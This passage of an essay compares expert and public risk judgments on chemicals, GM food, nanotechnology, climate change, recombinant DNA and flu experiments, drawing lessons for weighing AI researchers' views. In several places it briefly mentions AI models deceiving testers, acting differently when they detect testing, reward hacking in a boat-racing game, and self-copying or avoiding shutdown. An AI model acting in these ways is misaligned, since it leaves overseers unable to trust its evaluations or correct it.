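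The difference between industry and universities also shrank with each survey, from 27 points in the United States to 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The British gap could be due to chance, since only about 116 respondents worked in industry and 82 at universities. Gender could also explain a small part of it, since women made up 38 percent of the academics and 23 percent of the industry toxicologists. If women were 20 points more likely than men to agree with the statement about cancer, that would account for about 3 of the 10 points.

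Other British answers look more like selection. Academics were over 15 points more likely than industry toxicologists to see moderate or high risk in workplace chemicals and prescription drugs, but also in alcohol and suntanning. Chemical companies have little to gain from their staff thinking that suntanning is safe, so it seems more likely that people who worry less about risks in general are more willing to work for them, or that people who worry more prefer universities. Slovic and colleagues warn that the groups also differed in experience, with industry toxicologists doing more product testing, and that separating the causes would require a study designed to do so.

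In the AI Impacts survey, industry and academic researchers gave the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome. If incentives affect AI researchers as they seem to affect toxicologists, a general question about extinction may not reveal the effect. A better question would describe a safety test in which a model deceived its testers, and ask researchers how sure they are that the model would do the same after release. Company researchers might trust safety tests in general but doubt a test that finds a problem.

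### Whether the toxicologists were right

The principle that the dose makes the poison has held up, but toxicologists' confidence about particular chemicals and the rules for them has a more mixed record.

One of the test questions described a rubber chemical, 2-mercaptobenzothiazole, without naming it. Three-quarters of the Canadian toxicologists judged its toxicity to be low to moderate, but only a quarter found it acceptable in the rubber nipples of baby bottles. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has since classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That makes their reluctance about the nipples look sensible, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the toxicity, because the agency judges whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at ordinary doses.

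The toxicologists' judgment looks weaker on regulation. In 1994, 64 percent of the British toxicologists thought that chemical risks were sufficiently regulated in their country. By then, manufacturers had been using PFOA, a very long-lasting chemical, to make non-stick coatings for decades with little regulation. In 2023 the same agency classified it as carcinogenic to humans. A member of the public who avoided all chemicals would have been right to avoid PFOA, despite being wrong about most other chemicals.

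The experts also disagreed with each other more than their low level of concern suggests. When the British toxicologists read a summary of four animal studies of one chemical, only 8 of 312 agreed with the official panel's verdict on all four. Neil and colleagues conclude that disputes over chemicals may stem as much from weaknesses in the science as from the public's misconceptions. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that values influence scientists' views of risk too, particularly when they are "working at the limits of their expertise".

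### Genetically modified food

The widest gap is over genetically modified food. In 2014 Pew Research Center surveyed 2,002 American adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It reported in January 2015 that 88 percent of the scientists said genetically modified food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public.

Rowe and Wright's objection about demographics can't explain a gap of 51 points. Men in the public sample were more confident than women (47 percent against 28) but still 41 points behind the scientists. Self-interest doesn't explain the gap well either, because the association's members include astronomers and psychologists, most of whom earn nothing from genetically modified maize. They probably relied, reasonably, on colleagues who had studied the question rather than on their own knowledge.

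In 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested whether knowledge could explain differences of opinion within the public. They asked American adults how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them a quiz on science and genetics. The strongest opponents scored lowest on the quiz and rated their own understanding highest. The results were similar in samples from France and Germany and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

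This supports the idea that some opposition comes from ignorance, but it is still a correlation, and the quiz left out things an opponent might care about, such as who owns the seeds. It also casts doubt on surveys that let people rate their own knowledge, which is how Field measured familiarity with AI terms. If people with extreme opinions about AI also overrate what they know, his results could reverse the true relationship between knowledge and concern.

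In the same year, Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues ran a five-week experiment on 231 American undergraduates. Learning the basic science behind genetic modification made students more positive about genetically modified food, more willing to eat it and less likely to see it as risky. The experiment is close to the course lottery that would test whether learning machine learning reduces concern about alignment, and its results support the knowledge explanation. However, the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and five weeks is too short to show whether the change lasted.

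Later evidence supports the scientists on safety. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that genetically modified crops were less safe to eat than conventional ones. They also found that weeds had evolved resistance to the weedkillers used with some modified crops, which is a serious farming problem. That finding doesn't contradict the scientists Pew surveyed, because Pew had asked them only about eating the food.

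### Judging AI without a death toll

The experts' main advantage in these cases was a record of past harm. Slovic's 15 experts did well because they knew roughly how many people each hazard killed, and toxicologists could study rats and exposed workers. When Pew asked scientists about genetically modified food, Americans had been eating it for about 20 years. There is no such record for AI systems more capable than people, so a machine learning researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, whether 5 percent or zero, can't be based on one. These cases therefore don't show that the public is overreacting to AI or that calm AI researchers will turn out to be right.

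Pew's AI experts were as worried as the public about biased decisions and inaccurate information, which AI has already produced, much as the toxicologists were worried about smoking and asbestos. Experts in all these fields seem to worry most about harm that has already happened. That habit works well when a hazard starts small and leaves evidence. Reactor operators, for example, could learn from Three Mile Island, where the core partly melted but nobody died at the time. The habit would work badly if the first clear example of a hazard were a disaster that nobody could reverse.

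The tests also differ, because an AI model that can detect when it is being tested might behave differently during the test, which a chemical given to a rat cannot do. Years of good test results for such a model would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the same number of years of feeding modified maize to cattle.

AI researchers also agree with each other about the danger of AI much less than the scientists Pew surveyed did about genetically modified food. This makes it harder for the public to defer to experts on AI than on modified food, because people would first have to choose which experts to believe.

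## Technologies that worried experts as much or more

Expertise doesn't always make people calmer. American scientists worry more about climate change than other Americans do, and in the 1970s molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments because they feared creating a new disease. In several of these cases, researchers in neighbouring specialties disagreed, much as machine learning researchers and safety specialists do.

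### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses materials whose parts measure up to about 100 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Some materials behave differently at that size. Silver is harmless in a spoon, for example, but manufacturers use silver nanoparticles to kill bacteria.

*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compares the answers of 363 American nanotechnology researchers with well-cited papers and 1,015 American adults to the same questions. The researchers were more worried than the public about pollution and new health problems. According to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007), more than 30 percent of the researchers thought the technology might harm human health, compared with 20 percent of the public. The researchers were less worried about the other five risks in the survey: loss of privacy, job losses,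 an arms race, use by terrorists and self-replicating robots. They were also more hopeful about benefits such as better medical treatment.

The robots are the closest thing on this list to AI escaping human control. According to NSF, the American science agency that helped fund the survey, about one in ten members of the public saw them as a risk, compared with one in twenty researchers. The German AI experts were also less worried than the public about a loss of control.

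The researchers were concerned about health mostly because evidence was lacking. Patheos quotes Scheufele's summary of their attitude: "we don't know. The research hasn't been done." *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) cites a 2007 poll in which 42 percent of Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology. The public may have been less worried about side effects because it knew less about the technology.

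Surveys in other countries had the opposite result. *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007) compared 375 Swiss laypeople with 46 experts and found the laypeople more concerned. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* (Capon, Gillespie and colleagues, 2015) reported that 66 percent of the Australian public and 27 percent of nanotechnology academics surveyed in 2013 considered manufactured nanomaterials a risk to their health.

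The Australian academics were about as worried as the American researchers had been six years earlier, while the Australian public was more than three times as worried as the American public. The wording may explain much of this. Capon and colleagues told people that nanomaterials were already in some food containers, cosmetics and sunscreens before asking whether they agreed that these materials were a risk.

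Nanotechnology experts also disagreed with each other. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of 404 of them in the United States and Canada. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose each answer.

| Group | People | Benefits outweigh risks | Benefits greatly outweigh risks | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials | 180 | 81 | 61 | 11 |
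| Toxicologists and other safety scientists | 121 | 66 | 44 | 16 |
| Government regulators and their scientists | 103 | 58 | 28 | 23 |

The developers were the most confident, as the incentive explanation predicts. But toxicologists know more than developers about what a particle might do to a lung, so their greater concern could come from that knowledge.

Selection probably explains part of the difference too. Experts who saw more risk in ten other products and technologies, including vaccines and mobile phones, tended to see more in nanotechnology (a correlation of 0.48). Men made up 89 percent of the developers and 60 percent of the toxicologists. After Beaudrie and colleagues adjusted for gender, education and year of degree, the gap in perceived risk between these two groups was no longer statistically significant.

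Beaudrie and colleagues conclude that individual attitudes explain the experts' views better than their type of work does. But one of those attitudes was the belief that nanomaterials pose new and uncertain risks. A toxicologist may have formed that belief by testing nanomaterials, in which case adjusting for it would hide part of the effect of her expertise. Her work is less likely to have made her more afraid of vaccines, so adjusting for that fear would be less likely to hide such an effect.

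### Climate change

The members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science who were calm about genetically modified food were much more worried than the public about climate change. In Pew Research Center's *Elaborating on the Views of AAAS Scientists, Issue by Issue*, 77 percent of them called it a very serious problem. In a 2015 poll, 46 percent of American adults said the same of global warming. A generally calm or anxious temperament can't explain these scientists' views on both subjects. Politics may explain some of the climate gap, since members were much more likely than other Americans to be Democrats.

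Earth scientists were no more likely than the other members to call climate change very serious (77 percent of each group did). Specialisation made a bigger difference to what scientists thought was causing the warming. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed Earth scientists for a study published in 2009, and Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey ten years later in *Consensus revisited* (2021). The table gives the percentage who attributed warming to human activity. The later figures for particular disciplines come from LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*.

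| Group | 2009 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| All Earth scientists who answered | 82 | 91 |
| Economic geologists | 47 | 84 |
| Meteorologists | 64 | 91 |
| Climate specialists who published most on the subject | 97 | 100 |

The later study asked a stricter question, whether warming was mostly due to human activity, while the earlier one asked only whether human activity was a significant factor. Agreement still rose, most of all in the two disciplines whose views had been furthest from the specialists'. The first study included only 36 meteorologists, so their 64 percent has a margin of error of about 16 points, but the rise among economic geologists is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

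Economic geologists study deposits of minerals and fuels, and some work for mining or fossil fuel companies. Their lower agreement fits the incentive explanation. But their agreement rose by 37 points in a decade when the industry's interests hardly changed. Either the evidence persuaded many of them despite those interests, or many of the sceptics retired or stopped answering surveys.

### Deferring to the closest specialists

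Someone could apply the climate example to AI by comparing machine learning researchers to the meteorologists, who know a neighbouring subject well, and safety specialists to the climate scientists. On this view, the public should listen to the safety specialists, and machine learning researchers will eventually agree with them.

But high agreement among specialists doesn't by itself make them trustworthy. A survey of astrologers would probably find that belief in astrology rises with the number of horoscopes cast, because people who doubt it leave the field. Climate scientists deserve more deference because measurements could have proved them wrong. In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. If a brighter sun were causing the warming, both layers should have warmed. Satellites and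 weather balloons have since measured cooling in the stratosphere.

AI safety specialists warned that systems would chase a high score instead of doing what their designers wanted, and engineers have seen this happen many times. In a boat-racing game, for example, a system collected bonuses instead of racing. These cases are some evidence for the specialists' concern, since it would have been strong evidence against it if systems had reliably done what designers meant without special effort.

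These observations show that misalignment happens, but they can't show that it will become catastrophic or that developers will fail to correct it. The absence of an AI takeover so far is also a weak test, because specialists expect one only from systems far more capable than past systems. A better test is whether evaluators will find an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, because both sides of the 2023 debate said in advance that the answer would affect their estimates.

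The case for deferring to safety specialists is good on how existing models misbehave but much weaker on the probability of extinction. In the 2020 survey, their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent. Climate scientists who disagreed that much about what causes warming wouldn't deserve much deference either. This uncertainty isn't a reason to defer to unworried machine learning researchers instead, because their confidence about future systems hasn't been tested.

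Climate science also selects less strongly for worried people than AI safety does. A person can become a climate scientist out of an interest in clouds, and Doran and Zimmerman's respondents included well-known dissenters.

### The pause in genetic engineering

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the work and telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the virus's genes would get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and that laboratory workers could then catch the bacterium. Berg put off the experiments until he could be sure there was no risk.

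In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all observed the pause.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle that containment should match the estimated risk, start strict and change as evidence came in. Scientists doing the safest experiments only had to wear a laboratory coat and not eat at the bench. The riskiest permitted experiments required airlocks, showers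 and specially weakened bacteria. Scientists were to postpone some others, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

Only four or five people voted against the statement. They included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter calling for the pause. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording.

The National Institutes of Health turned the statement into formal rules in 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Fredrickson, the agency's director at the time, writes that the rules were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. By then, experience was beginning to suggest that the dangers were very small.

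Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, accepts that the people who had seen no risk turned out to be right. Scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments by then, and nobody had documented a resulting hazard to public health. Caution doesn't seem to explain this record, since relaxing the precautions apparently didn't lead to accidents. It is a more plausible explanation for the safety of work with deadly germs, which laboratories still keep under strict containment.

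The caution could still have been sensible. Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge the meeting by the later absence of harm, which nobody there could have known about. The pause delayed some experiments by about seven months, and the rules slowed others for a few years. Those were fairly short delays to accept if there was even a small chance of spreading a cancer virus. Berg also credits the meeting with winning the public's trust. Legislators proposed controls on the research in the 1970s, but none became federal law.

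Critics have seen self-interest in this outcome. An essay summarized by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's real legacy was a model in which scientists govern themselves. Fredrickson's account gives this some support. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and outside regulators, which made them more determined to show they could settle the matter themselves. Experts can therefore have an incentive to express worry if they expect that outsiders would otherwise impose stricter rules.

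Even so, the episode is strong evidence that people don't always play down the dangers of work they profit from, since Berg and his colleagues stood to gain more than almost anyone from continuing. It also shows that people can know how to make something without knowing what it might do. Many of these scientists were biochemists who, according to the National Library of Medicine, treated viruses more like chemical reagents than like germs. The Asilomar statement acknowledged that molecular biologists didn't usually test how bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and called for help from people who did.

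### Virologists and more transmissible viruses

Influenza researchers have not reached a similar agreement about their most controversial experiments. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that such work would start a pandemic, while supporters said it could help identify dangerous strains before they caused one.

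Flu researchers paused the work for about a year in 2012, but the dispute continued. In 2014 a group that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to such experiments until the risks had been properly assessed. A rival group, which included many virologists, answered that laboratories could do the experiments safely. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson was among the critics, so the dispute didn't split strictly by profession.

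The two sides' estimates differed by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in a laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that it would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

Much of this difference arose because Lipsitch and Inglesby started from the record of infections in high-security laboratories generally, whereas Fouchier gave a lot of weight to the extra precautions in his own. He knew his laboratory better than they did, but people who run a dangerous facility can easily overlook a way for it to fail, as the nuclear engineers did.

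Biologists have found it easier to agree about mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognize them. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* reports that scientists at a meeting for Asilomar's 50th anniversary agreed on the need for firm limits on such research. It complains that experiments on flu viruses got much less attention, and suggests this was partly because senior American health officials had already taken a position on them. Biosafety Now campaigns against such experiments, so it isn't neutral. But it is plausible that scientists found mirror life easier to give up because few had built careers on it.

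### Why some experts worry more

These cases might differ from nuclear power, chemicals and genetically modified food in whether the experts gain from the technology, whether anyone has observed serious harm from it, and whether the experts build it or study its effects.

| Experts | Gain from the technology? | Serious harm already observed? | Main work | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | Little | Yes | Studying effects | Higher than the public's |
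| Nanomaterial developers | Yes | No | Building | Lower than toxicologists' |
| Nanomaterial toxicologists | Less directly | Mainly in laboratory tests | Studying effects | Higher than developers' |
| Molecular biologists in 1974 | Yes | No | Building | High enough to pause their own work |
| Researchers who alter flu viruses | Yes | Not from these experiments | Building | Generally lower than their critics' |

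The molecular biologists had a great deal to gain and still warned of the risks, so whether experts stand to gain from a technology doesn't by itself determine whether they worry about it. They also gave their warning before anyone had been harmed, although experts usually worry most about harms that have already happened.

The difference between people who build a technology and people who study its effects is more consistent. Life scientists were also more worried about nuclear waste than physicists and engineers were. But the toxicologists who studied ordinary chemicals were less worried than the public, so studying effects doesn't always make people worry. They had decades of measurements showing which doses were harmful, while the scientists who studied nanomaterials in 2010 had far fewer. Experts on a technology's effects may worry most when they know how it could do harm but can't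 yet measure how likely that is.

Five cases, chosen because experts worried or disagreed, can't establish this as a general rule. But if it is roughly right, AI safety specialists would be more worried than machine learning researchers whether or not advanced AI turns out to be dangerous. They study how it could go wrong, and there is no record of systems more capable than people that could reassure them.
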